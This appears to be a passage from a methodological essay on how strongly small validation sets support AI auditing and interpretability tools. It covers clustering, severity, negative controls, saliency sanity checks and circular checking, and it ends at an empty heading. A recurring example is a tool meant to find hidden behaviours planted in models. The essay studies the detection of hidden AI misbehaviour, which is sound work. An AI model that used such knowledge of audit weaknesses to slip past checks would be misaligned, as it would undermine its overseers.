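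Using the upper bound instead of a prior is not always cautious, though some people prefer it for that reason. Winkler and colleagues had a personal reason to doubt its caution. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. At that rate, and with a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, the probability that Casey was ill is about 2 per cent. With a prior based on what medical experts knew about the test, it is about 5 per cent. The higher false-alarm rate made the illness look less likely, which is not cautious if the danger is failing to treat a sick child. Similarly, a company that assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for its tool will be too quick to dismiss a verdict of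 "present".

### What counts as one case

The company's tool tests each model on two thousand questions, so validating it on five models produced ten thousand answers. The formula's *n* is still 5, because the tool gives one verdict per model. Many evaluations report a score for each item, which makes it easy to use the number of items as *n* by mistake.

Suppose a model grades other models' answers, and its developers validate it on 200 items from each of three tasks, such as marking history essays, checking arithmetic and reviewing code. If the grader is unusually bad at history, it will misgrade many of the history items, so the 600 results aren't independent. Another history item would reveal little about how well the grader does on a fourth subject.

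Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, the share of the total variation in scores that lies between tasks rather than within them. It is also the correlation between two items from the same task. Let each item's score have variance σ², and let a task have *m* items. The variance of the sum of their scores is the *m* separate variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of items:

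*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

For independent items the sum would have a variance of only *m*σ². Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish called the *design effect*. Adding up several tasks that are independent of each other doesn't change this factor. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise average. With *k* tasks of *m* items each it is

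*km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.2 = 40.8, so the 600 items give about as much information as 15 independent items. Writing more items for the same three tasks would hardly help, because the effective size approaches *k*/ρ, which is 15 here, as *m* grows. With only 60 items, 20 per task, the effective size would have been 12.5. If the developers had instead spread their 600 items over 30 tasks, with 20 items each, it would have been 125.

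A correlation of 0.2 is high but plausible. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations fall between 0 and 0.20, though they vary very widely. Even a tiny correlation matters when the clusters are large. According to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 with 1,000 observations per cluster makes the standard error 3.3 times as large as a naive analysis would report.

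Evaluators of AI models often collect several answers to each question, which creates clusters within the tasks too. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such analyses, reports that Miller (2024) found that standard errors that allow for clustering can be more than three times the naive ones. The gap would have been far wider for one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that start misbehaving broadly after narrow training. Counting each row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold, so the study treats a prompt, all its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit.

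The correction needs many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 for the standard methods. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time do so 8 to 12 per cent of the time. Three clusters are too few to estimate ρ reliably.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines how much model rankings depend on chance in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made of faults in real software projects, where many of the tasks share a code repository. It draws new sets of tasks at random from the existing ones. Keeping each repository's share of the tasks fixed, instead of drawing from all of them together, changed the number of models in the top group by at most one. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on small shifts in the mix of these repositories. It doesn't show that clusters matter little,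 because drawing this way still treats tasks within a repository as independent. It also doesn't show how the models would do on a repository outside the benchmark, which is what someone with their own code wants to know.

The company's five models may form a cluster in this sense too. If one team trained them all from the same starting model with the same recipe, a tool that detects traces of that recipe would succeed on all five for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.5 between the verdicts, the five models count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent ones. As a rough guide, putting 1.7 into the formula for the upper bound raises it from 45 to 83 per cent.

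### Predicting a fourth task

Suppose the grader's accuracy on the three tasks was 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The average is 0.90, and a developer who treats the 600 items as independent would report a 95 per cent interval of about 0.88 to 0.92. That interval describes how precisely the developer knows the average over these three tasks. Someone using the grader on a fourth task needs a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the grader's accuracy on that task.

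Treat the tasks' accuracies as independent draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation σ. The fourth accuracy will differ from the average of the first three for two reasons. It varies around the true mean, with variance σ², and the average of *k* tasks is itself off from the true mean, with variance σ²/*k*. The difference therefore has variance σ²(1 + 1/*k*). Since σ is unknown, the developer replaces it with *s*, the standard deviation of the observed accuracies, and pays for the uncertainty in *s* by using Student's *t* distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom:

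mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*).

Here *s* is 0.05, and *t* for two degrees of freedom is 4.30, compared with 1.96 when σ is known. The margin is 4.30 × 0.05 × 1.155, or about 0.25, so the interval runs from 0.65 to 1.15. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, the range in practice is about 0.65 to 1. The grader might be nearly perfect on the fourth subject, or wrong about a third of the time.

These three accuracies correspond to an intraclass correlation of only about 0.02, a tenth of the value in the earlier example, yet the interval is still this wide. More items per task would barely narrow it, because most of the width comes from having only three tasks. Fifteen tasks with the same average and spread would raise the lower end to about 0.79. Even with unlimited tasks, the lower end would only reach about 0.80, because accuracy differs between tasks.

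The lower end of 0.65 also depends on assuming a normal distribution. Three numbers cannot confirm that assumption, and the impossible upper end is already a reason to doubt it. If the developer does the same calculation on the logarithm of the odds of a correct verdict, which keeps every accuracy between 0 and 1, the interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.995. A simpler calculation does not require choosing a distribution. If all four tasks come from the same source, each is equally likely to be the hardest, so there is a one in four chance that the grader does worse on the fourth than on any of the first three. To reduce that chance to one in 20, the developer would need to validate the grader on 19 tasks.

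Some evaluators do count by task. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), each model ran five times on each of fifteen tasks in each of three conditions. The paper treats the task as the unit of analysis, so it compares its regression results with a *t* distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of tasks. It presents its intervals only as descriptions of those fifteen tasks, though most readers of a benchmark want a broader claim.

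### An old complaint about words

Psychologists have argued for 60 years about how far results from a few test items generalize. In an experiment on reading, each participant sees a set of words, and the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about nouns or verbs in general. By the 1960s researchers routinely accounted for having tested only some people, but they treated the words they tested as if there were no others. The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman objected in 1964, and Herbert Clark made the objection famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Items are a *fixed effect* when the researcher cares only about the particular ones tested. Clark argued that if the items stand for a larger class, the analysis must treat them as a sample from that class, which is called a *random effect*.

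Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real difference to find. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among people but not words, or among words but not people, gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should have.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same habit in brain imaging. They compare two titles for an imaginary paper. In the first, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, although an analysis that treats the six words as fixed supports only the first. In *The Generalizability Crisis*, Yarkoni (2020) extends the criticism to tasks and research sites, which psychologists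 also clearly mean to generalise over but seldom treat as samples. The company's claim that its tool "finds hidden behaviours" is like the second title, but its evidence covers five particular behaviours.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate the two claims in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a guide written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across a broader population of similar questions. A model can have a single number for benchmark accuracy but a wide interval for generalized accuracy.

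### The assumption that the cases are a random sample

Like Laplace's rule with its urn, every number in this section depends on the assumption that the validation cases are a random sample of the kind of case the method will be used on next. The upper bound uses the same error probability *p* for new cases as for old ones, and the prediction interval treats the fourth task as a draw from the same distribution as the first three. The effective sample size corrects for similarity between items, but it still depends on the tasks having been picked at random.

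In practice hardly anyone draws test cases at random. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, treats its 1,000 tasks as drawn from a "hypothetical super-population". Nobody has a list of that population, so the tasks can't be a random sample from it. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) defends this practice, arguing that treating items as a random effect doesn't require selecting them fully at random and only reflects the fact that the researcher could have chosen others. This is a fair defence of the model, but it limits the results to items the researcher could have chosen. The five successes are some evidence about other behaviours the company's testers could have planted, but they don't cover a behaviour that appears only after hours of work alone on a computer, because the testers could not have planted one.

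No calculation on the validation results can check this assumption. Two companies could have the same tool, the same five test models and the same five correct verdicts, but the first plans to use the tool on a sixth model of the same kind, and the second on a model of a kind nobody has tested. Any formula applied to these results will give both companies the same answer, although the second has much less reason to rely on it. Testing more models of the old kind would narrow both companies' intervals equally.

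The results can sometimes show where a method may fail. If the grader's accuracy had fallen steadily as the essays got longer, its developers would have reason to distrust it on very long ones. But the lack of such a decline among short essays is weak evidence about long ones. To judge whether the cases they tested are representative of the next one, the developers need information beyond the scores, such as how the tasks were chosen, what was left out, and what makes the grader succeed or fail.

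## What makes one validation case stronger evidence than another

A success is stronger evidence that a tool is good the less likely a bad tool was to achieve it. If a planted behaviour is so blatant that any tool would find it, finding it is hardly evidence that the tool is good. The upper bound on a tool's error rate doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on how many cases the tool got right, so an easy case counts as much as a hard one.

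In *Severe Testing* (2025), Deborah Mayo turns this idea into two conditions for a *severe test*. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and there must be a high probability that the hypothesis would not have passed so well if it were false. The same data can therefore test one claim severely and another hardly at all. In Mayo's example, 100 temperature readings from a body of water average 152°F, with a standard error of 1. If the true temperature were 150 or lower, at least about 98 per cent of such averages would be below 152, so the claim that the water is above 150 has passed a severe test. This percentage, the severity, falls to 84 for the claim that the water is above 151 and to 16 for the claim that it is above 153.

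The company can do the same calculation for its five successes. A tool with accuracy *r* makes at least one mistake in five cases with probability 1 − *r*⁵, and this is the severity with which five successes test the claim that the tool's accuracy is above *r*. The severity is 97 per cent for the claim that the tool is more accurate than a coin flip (*r* = 0.5), 67 per cent for the claim that it is right more than 80 per cent of the time, and 23 per cent for the claim that it is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

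### Comparing a good tool with its rivals

A *likelihood ratio* expresses a similar idea by comparing two hypotheses. It is the probability of the results if one hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the other is true. A tool that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of passing five cases, while a tool that tosses a coin has a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵). Five successes therefore favour the 95 per cent tool by about 25 to 1. But an 80 per cent tool has a 33 per cent chance of passing all five, so the same record favours the 95 per cent tool over it by only about 2.4 to 1. A few cases can therefore rule out a useless method without separating a good one from a mediocre one. The company would need 19 successes in a row to favour the 95 per cent tool over the 80 per cent one by about 25 to 1.

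Cases that are hard to pass by guessing help distinguish an accurate tool from a guesser, but not from a less accurate tool. Suppose the tool has to pick the planted behaviour from a list of ten instead of reporting "present" or "absent". A guesser is then right once in ten, and five successes favour the 95 per cent tool over the guesser by about 77,000 to 1. They still favour it over the 80 per cent tool by only 2.4 to 1, because the 80 per cent tool still finds the right answer four times in five.

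To separate good tools from mediocre ones, the company needs cases that mediocre tools tend to fail. If good tools pass a kind of case 90 per cent of the time and mediocre ones 40 per cent, five successes on such cases favour a good tool by about 58 to 1. But the testers would have to know in advance which cases mediocre tools tend to fail, and a score on deliberately hard cases is a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary ones.

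Mayo warns against treating evidence that favours a hypothesis over one rival as support for the hypothesis in general. A single white swan favours "90 per cent of swans are white" over "all swans are black" by an infinite likelihood ratio, because it would be impossible if all swans were black. But the true share might still be 30 per cent. She contrasts this with the eclipse observations that tested Einstein's prediction of how far the sun bends starlight. After showing that the bending exceeded the Newtonian value, physicists still had to refute, one by one, several explanations that would have saved Newton's theory. Many of these explanations fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did.

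### Cases where the property is absent

All five of the company's test models had a planted behaviour. A tool that reports "present" for every model would get all five right, while a tool that is 95 per cent accurate would do so 77 per cent of the time. The company's five correct results are therefore slightly more likely with the useless tool than with the accurate one, by a ratio of about 1.3 to 1.

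Laboratories protect themselves against this with controls. A *positive control* is a case where the testers know that the property is present, and a *negative control* is one where they know it is absent. A tool that always reports "present" fails the first negative control, and one that always reports "absent" fails the first positive control. (Models with planted behaviours are positive controls for auditing tools.)

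Negative controls also expose less extreme tools. The company's tool might report "present" for nine models in ten, whether or not they have a hidden behaviour, or it might have 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity. Each further planted behaviour it detects favours the second possibility by 0.95/0.9, or 1.06 to 1. Correctly clearing one clean model favours the second possibility by 0.95/0.1, or 9.5 to 1. The tool would have to detect planted behaviours in 42 more models to provide as much evidence.

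The clean models must resemble the models with planted behaviours in everything except the hidden behaviour. If the testers gave extra training only to the models with planted behaviours, a tool that detects only extra training would pass every control. The testers could prevent this by training the clean models in the same way on harmless material.

### The sanity checks for saliency maps

There is a well-known case of missing negative controls in research on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a classifier's answer. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, and a map that outlined the bird in a photograph looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that an edge detector produces strikingly similar pictures without using the classifier.

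They devised two checks. In one, they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, either in more and more layers, starting from the output, or in one layer at a time, and made the maps again. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new classifier, which had to memorise the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new pictures. A map that reflects what a classifier has learned should change in both cases. Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however many layers were random. With two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, even though the maps' positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken such a map for a genuine explanation.

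Later work weakened the verdict on individual methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some of the pictures contained only one object. A picture of a handwritten digit has nothing else to highlight, so a random network may produce the same map as a trained one, and that map may be right. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks would differ. For example, they placed an espresso beside a baboon and trained the classifier to name only the object from the group that included espressos. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the check on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a map should depend on the model, but they suspect that the check, when done carefully, is too weak to distinguish between most methods.

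*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found a fault in the opposite direction. The check rewards maps that change, so random noise, which changes completely each time, gets an excellent score despite being uninformative. The paper also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network's processing intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When the researchers covered parts of the pictures to see which ones affected the classifier's answer, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than several methods that had beaten it in the randomisation check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports that conclusions from sanity checks on images do not directly transfer to text.

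The randomisation check remains useful for detecting a method whose output does not depend on the model at all. It cannot rank the methods that pass. A failure needs further investigation, because the supposed negative control may still contain what the method is meant to find.

Researchers have since found similar problems in other methods for explaining neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper collects reports of several types of method that produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends also running each method on a randomised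 copy of the network, but calls this a low bar.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a program that tries to break a network's internal activity down into separate features that people can understand. For a positive control, they generated artificial activity from 3,200 features they defined. In their more realistic version, where some features occurred much more often than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Yet those three designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activity, which looks like a good score to someone who doesn't know the true features.

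One negative control used autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values and the rest trained. On real models, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing model behavior, against 0.72. They still learned something, so they don't show how an autoencoder would score with no learning at all. But a score that barely changes when most of the learning is removed is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

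### Passing a case from memory

A method can also pass a positive control without doing the work that the case is meant to test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to explain *circuits*, the groups of components inside a language model that carry out a particular task. In one such task, the model completes a sentence about one of two named people giving something to the other by naming the recipient. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, proposed hypotheses about each component, ran experiments and revised its explanation. The researchers validated it on six circuits for which people had already published analyses. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones, and the agent seemed competitive with the human experts.

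The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for the two-names task, without letting it run any experiments. It listed the circuit's components and their roles. The validation had not revealed this knowledge, because Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations had used different terms from the original paper, and its answers had contained mistakes. For other circuits, Claude did not claim to know the published findings but could often guess something close to them. Having few roles to choose from made guessing easier. In one of the six circuits, the experts had distinguished only two roles, so a blind guess would be right about half the time.

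If the agent already knew the answer, it would probably have passed whether or not it could analyse a circuit, so the likelihood ratio for that case is close to 1. Haklay and colleagues tested how far memory explained the results by mixing the experimental data with scrambled data. The agent's accuracy on the two-names circuit hardly changed with moderate scrambling but fell substantially when more than 70 per cent of the data was scrambled, so memory alone cannot account for its success. The steady accuracy at lower levels is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been remembering the answer or detecting the pattern despite the noise.

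A comparison with a simpler system also suggests that the cases were not a hard test of the agent's research ability. The simpler system did about as well, even though it designed no experiments and answered in one step from a fixed set of results. Success on circuits that have no published explanation, and where guessing the usual roles gives wrong answers, would be stronger evidence that an agent can investigate unfamiliar circuits.

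### Choosing the winner after seeing the scores

A case that would test one method well becomes a weak test when developers try many methods on it and keep the best, as with the forty coin-tossing versions of the company's tool. Even with only 20 coin-tossing methods, the chance that at least one passes all five cases is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47 per cent. If one of the 20 is instead a good method, right 95 per cent of the time, and the other 19 toss coins, that chance rises to about 88 per cent. So learning that "our best method passed every case" favours the presence of one good method over 20 coin-tossing ones by only 1.9 to 1.

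Statisticians disagree about how such a search affects the evidence for the winner. Mayo argues that it makes the test less severe, because the procedure would often have produced a perfect record even if none of the methods were good. Her opponents Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers follow the *likelihood principle*, which holds that the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. On this view, developers who can see all 20 scores may still say that the winner's five successes favour it over a coin by 25 to 1. They account for the search in their prior beliefs. If they expected one method in 20 to be good, the odds that the winner is good rise from 1:19 to about 25:19, a probability of 57 per cent.

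Mayo replies that lowering the prior places the fault in the claim's plausibility, when it lies in the test's ability to find errors. *Error and Inference* (2011), a Bayesian commentary on her earlier work, expresses doubt that the usual significance tests achieve the severity she wants, and raises the question of why, if they do, a likelihood comparison would not achieve it too. The dispute matters little to a customer who hears only about the winner, because on either view they need to know how many methods lost.

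Developers can have the same problem with a single method. If they adjust its instructions after every failure until it passes all five cases, they have in effect tried many methods, and may not remember how many. They can avoid this by using *held-out cases*, which they set aside and do not look at until they have finished choosing and adjusting. A method that guesses by coin toss has only a 1 in 32 chance of passing five held-out cases, however many methods the developers tried before choosing it. But if they see the results, change the method and try again, the held-out cases become part of the tuning, and over 20 rounds the chance that coin tossing passes all five at least once is 47 per cent. Developers who expect to compare 20 methods on the same cases can use nine cases instead of five, which lowers this chance to about 4 per cent.

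Publishing a check has a similar effect, because other people can then design methods to pass it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies existing saliency methods so that they pass the checks of Adebayo and colleagues. The modification may well improve the maps, as the paper suggests. But passing is weaker evidence for a method designed to pass those checks than for one designed without knowledge of them.

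### Deciding in advance what counts as a success

Held-out cases don't help if the testers can decide afterwards what counts as a success. Suppose a model gives wrong drug doses to users who mention a certain city, and the tool describes the model as "sometimes careless about medicine". A tester with no criterion set in advance may decide that this is close enough, while one who had written down beforehand that the tool must identify the city would record a miss.

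Testers can also inflate a result by discarding cases. Training a model to misbehave sometimes fails, so when the tool misses a behaviour, testers may blame the training and replace the model. If they do this after every miss until they have five cases, even a tool that guesses by coin toss will score five out of five, after ten models on average. Before running the tool, testers should therefore confirm that each behaviour is present and write down the number of cases, the scoring rule and the grounds for excluding a model.

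Medicine has rules against similar practices. Mayo describes a researcher whose trial finds no benefit from a treatment, and who then searches through patients' ages, jobs and medical conditions until some group seems to have done better. US law requires clinical trials to specify in advance which outcomes they will measure. But *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) argues that registering a plan does not help others judge how severe a test was if researchers may depart from it. This is a reason to publish the departures along with the plan. Mayo's account requires people to check how researchers actually carried out the test, including anything they left out of their report.

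### Whether varied cases are better than similar ones

Many philosophers have held that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. One explanation is that varied evidence rules out more rival hypotheses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a translation model that must choose the gender of "doctor" in Spanish. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to every sentence about a male doctor may represent "doctor" or "male". A sentence about a female doctor could help determine which it represents, while another hundred sentences about male doctors would not.

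The company has the same problem if its five test models share a training recipe and its tool may be detecting only traces of that recipe. If a recipe detector and a general tool would each find 95 per cent of the behaviours planted this way, no number of successes on such models changes the odds of which one the company has. Suppose the testers then plant a behaviour by a method that leaves no such traces. If a general tool would find it 95 per cent of the time and a recipe detector would report "present" only 5 per cent of the time, one success multiplies the odds in favour of the general tool by 19.

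Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), using a model of reports from possibly unreliable instruments, that more varied evidence does not always bring stronger confirmation. Suppose the company knows very little about its tools, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being perfectly reliable. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which reports "present" one time in five regardless of the truth. Two "present" reports about a model from two independent tools favour a hidden behaviour by about 5.1 to 1. Two from the same tool favour it by about 7.3 to 1. The reports from the single tool are stronger evidence because a randomiser would seldom report "present" twice, so the second report also supports the tool's reliability, whereas with two tools there is only one report from each.

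In 2013 the philosopher François Claveau replied that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. If one unreliable tool in five always reports "present" and the others always report "absent", running the same tool again adds no information. Two "present" reports then favour a hidden behaviour by 2.25 to 1 if they come from one tool, and by 5.1 to 1 if they come from two independent tools. Claveau also found that making partly independent sources more independent does not always strengthen confirmation. He and Olivier Grenier reported further exceptions in 2019, and concluded that favouring varied evidence is at best a rule of thumb.

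Bovens and Hartmann's result concerns several instruments and one question, whereas the company has one tool and several test models, but the same reasoning applies. Repeating similar cases exposes a method that succeeds by luck much better than it exposes one that succeeds because of something the cases share. After five successes, the company has good evidence against luck. Success on a sixth model made with the same recipe would multiply the odds that the tool works rather than guesses by another 1.9, but would do nothing to rule out that the tool is only detecting the recipe. The company should therefore make the sixth model differently.

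If the tool fails on the new kind of case, the company may find it hard to tell why. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied automatic scores for how well people can interpret the features that sparse autoencoders find. A feature that scores well on one collection of texts and badly on another may be easier to interpret in the first, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the scoring method is flawed. But on most of the measures, the ten highest-scoring features changed almost completely when the researchers drew a new random sample from the same collection, although the average score hardly changed. The company can make a similar check by training a second model with the new recipe and seeing whether the tool fails again.

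## Where the right answers come from

Testers who count a method's successes assume that they know the right answers. If the company's testers had taken those answers from the auditing tool itself, its perfect record would be no evidence that it works. Few testers would do this directly, but many take their answers from a source that resembles the method or depends on it, and they can make the same mistake without noticing. Philosophers have studied the direct version most closely in the case of the senses, which nobody seems able to check without using them.

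### Using the senses to check the senses

The simplest argument that sense perception is reliable is a *track-record argument*, which Alston writes out as a list of cases. In each case, somebody formed a belief by perception, such as that there was a tree in front of her, and the belief was true. The cases involve different people at different times. If 97 per cent of a large and carefully chosen sample of such beliefs are true, we can infer by induction that perception is reliable.

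But somebody had to look to find out that there really was a tree. Less direct arguments have the same problem. People who trust their senses make successful predictions, and independent observers usually agree about what is in front of them, which would be surprising if the senses were unreliable. Yet people learn that a prediction came true by looking, and that another observer agrees by listening to her. Alston imagines an ecology so exact that it could work out where a goldfinch had been, as astronomers worked out Neptune's position before anyone had seen it. The ecologists would still have built their science on observations. Alston calls a source of beliefs *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

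Arguments like these are *epistemically circular*, meaning that they support the reliability of a source with premises obtained by trusting that source. Alston nevertheless claims that such an argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose that someone is justified in believing there is a tree if she seems to see one and has no strong reason to think otherwise. Then she doesn't first need to justify her trust in her eyesight. She can use beliefs like this one as justified premises in a good induction, which gives her belief that perception is reliable a justification it didn't have before. A critic might insist that she must already be justified in trusting her eyes. Alston replies that the critic would then have to make a similar demand about that justification, and so on without end, and that since the demands have to stop somewhere, they may as well stop at the beginning.

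Alston accepted that the argument cannot convince anyone who really doubts her senses, because she will doubt the premises as well. It also cannot satisfy someone who wants an argument for every premise, because after a few steps one of the premises would have to be that perception is reliable. In 1993 he added a more damaging point. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a crystal gazer can use a track-record argument to show that it is. People ask about reliability to separate trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, and an argument equally available to the crystal gazer doesn't help them do that.

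Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, argue that Alston's view has worse consequences than he thought. They imagine two women, Susan and Sally. When Susan seems to see a lake, she believes there is a lake. When Sally seems to see one, she believes that there is no lake and that she is in a simulation like the one in *The Matrix*, but she gets by because she acts as if the lake were real. Either woman could use her own way of forming beliefs to check her past beliefs, and she would find an excellent record. Susan realises this and stops believing that her way of forming beliefs is reliable. Lynch and Silva think that nobody could blame her. But if Alston is right, her track-record argument still justifies the belief she gave up, and if she has read Alston, she justifiably believes that it does. Lynch and Silva also hold that people deserve blame if they suspend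 a belief while thinking they have justification for it. These claims cannot all be true, which Lynch and Silva take as a reason to doubt that circular arguments can justify anything in such a disagreement.

The company does not have to settle this dispute, because its tool is not a basic source like eyesight. Even if circular support is the best anyone can have for eyesight, a company that relies on circular support for a tool is ignoring better evidence that it could get.

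### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a circular argument about an ordinary instrument. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works, but she has no reason to believe that it does, or that it doesn't. She never checks the tank in any other way. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, sets out her reasoning in steps like these:

1. The gauge reads "full".
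2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right on this occasion.
4. She repeats steps 1 to 3 on many days, with various readings, and concludes that the gauge was right every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Vogel meant this as an objection to Goldman's theory, reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge, deduction and induction are all reliable, so the theory seems to imply that her belief in step 5 is justified. Yet she would have reached the same conclusion if the gauge had been stuck at "full". Philosophers call her procedure *bootstrapping*.

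Roxanne could easily have checked the gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. In real life she would hardly need one. Bondy points out in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* that drivers already have a check on the gauge, because they see the needle fall as they drive and rise when they fill up. To remove this check from the story, he suggests that Roxanne never drives the car and only switches it on each day to read the gauge.

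Most philosophers agree that Roxanne has gone wrong, but they disagree about where. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, argues that she is conducting a "no-lose investigation". Before she starts, she has no justification for believing the gauge is reliable. She knows nothing she does will give her evidence that it is unreliable. And if the theory that licenses her reasoning is correct, she also knows that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. Every story the jester tells happens to be true, but the king has learned nothing. In Mayo's terms, his test had no severity, since the jester would have passed it whatever the truth was.

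Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, thinks the mistake comes earlier, at step 2. He thinks Roxanne needs a reason to believe the gauge is reliable before she can conclude from a "full" reading that the tank is full. Once she is allowed step 2, he argues, the rest of her reasoning is very hard to resist. If the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, then the gauge is right. If it is right ten days running, its readings are very unlikely to be random, because a random gauge with five possible readings would be right ten times in a row only about once in 10 million attempts. Anyone who rejects her conclusion should therefore reject her trust in the individual readings.

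Barnett also works out how far she should trust them. Suppose that someone has a barometer that reads either "high" or "low", and thinks it equally likely to be perfect or to give random readings. A perfect barometer is right 100 per cent of the time and a random one 50 per cent, so the probability that the next reading is right is

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

Barnett calls this average the barometer's *expected reliability*. If high and low pressure are equally common, its owner should have 75 per cent confidence in each reading. After 100 readings she should still think the barometer is equally likely to be perfect, with 100 correct readings, or random, with about 50. The readings alone cannot change these odds, because both kinds of barometer are equally likely to produce them. If she treats every reading as certainly right, she has already assumed that the barometer is perfect, so her 100 "successes"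 are not evidence that it is.

If every source needed prior support of this kind, people might never be justified in trusting their senses. Titelbaum and Barnett both mention James Van Cleve's argument that we may have to accept either bootstrapping or scepticism. This is a problem for Barnett's principle as a general theory of knowledge, but a much smaller one for fuel gauges and auditing tools, because people can use one instrument to justify trusting another.

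*Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* proposes making that kind of support a condition of justification, by adding to reliabilism the requirement that a person's other methods of forming beliefs have appropriately tested the method. On this view, Roxanne could repair her argument by checking the gauge with a dipstick. Briesen suggests that reliabilists may not need an extra condition. Bootstrapping supports trusting a broken gauge just as much as a good one, so they can call it an unreliable process, provided that they can explain why this is the right way to describe what Roxanne did.

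The company would learn something different from each of these diagnoses. From Titelbaum's, it would learn to ask before a validation begins whether any possible outcome would count against the tool. But a procedure can satisfy him and still be poor evidence. Suppose the testers take their reference answers from last year's version of the tool. The two versions might disagree, so this is not a no-lose investigation. Yet if both versions overlook the same behaviours, they will agree about models that have them. Barnett would expose this problem by asking why the testers trust last year's version. Requiring "another method" would not expose it, because last year's version technically is another method. Titelbaum complains that philosophers have said very little about what makes a check independent.

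### Calibrating an instrument for an unknown signal

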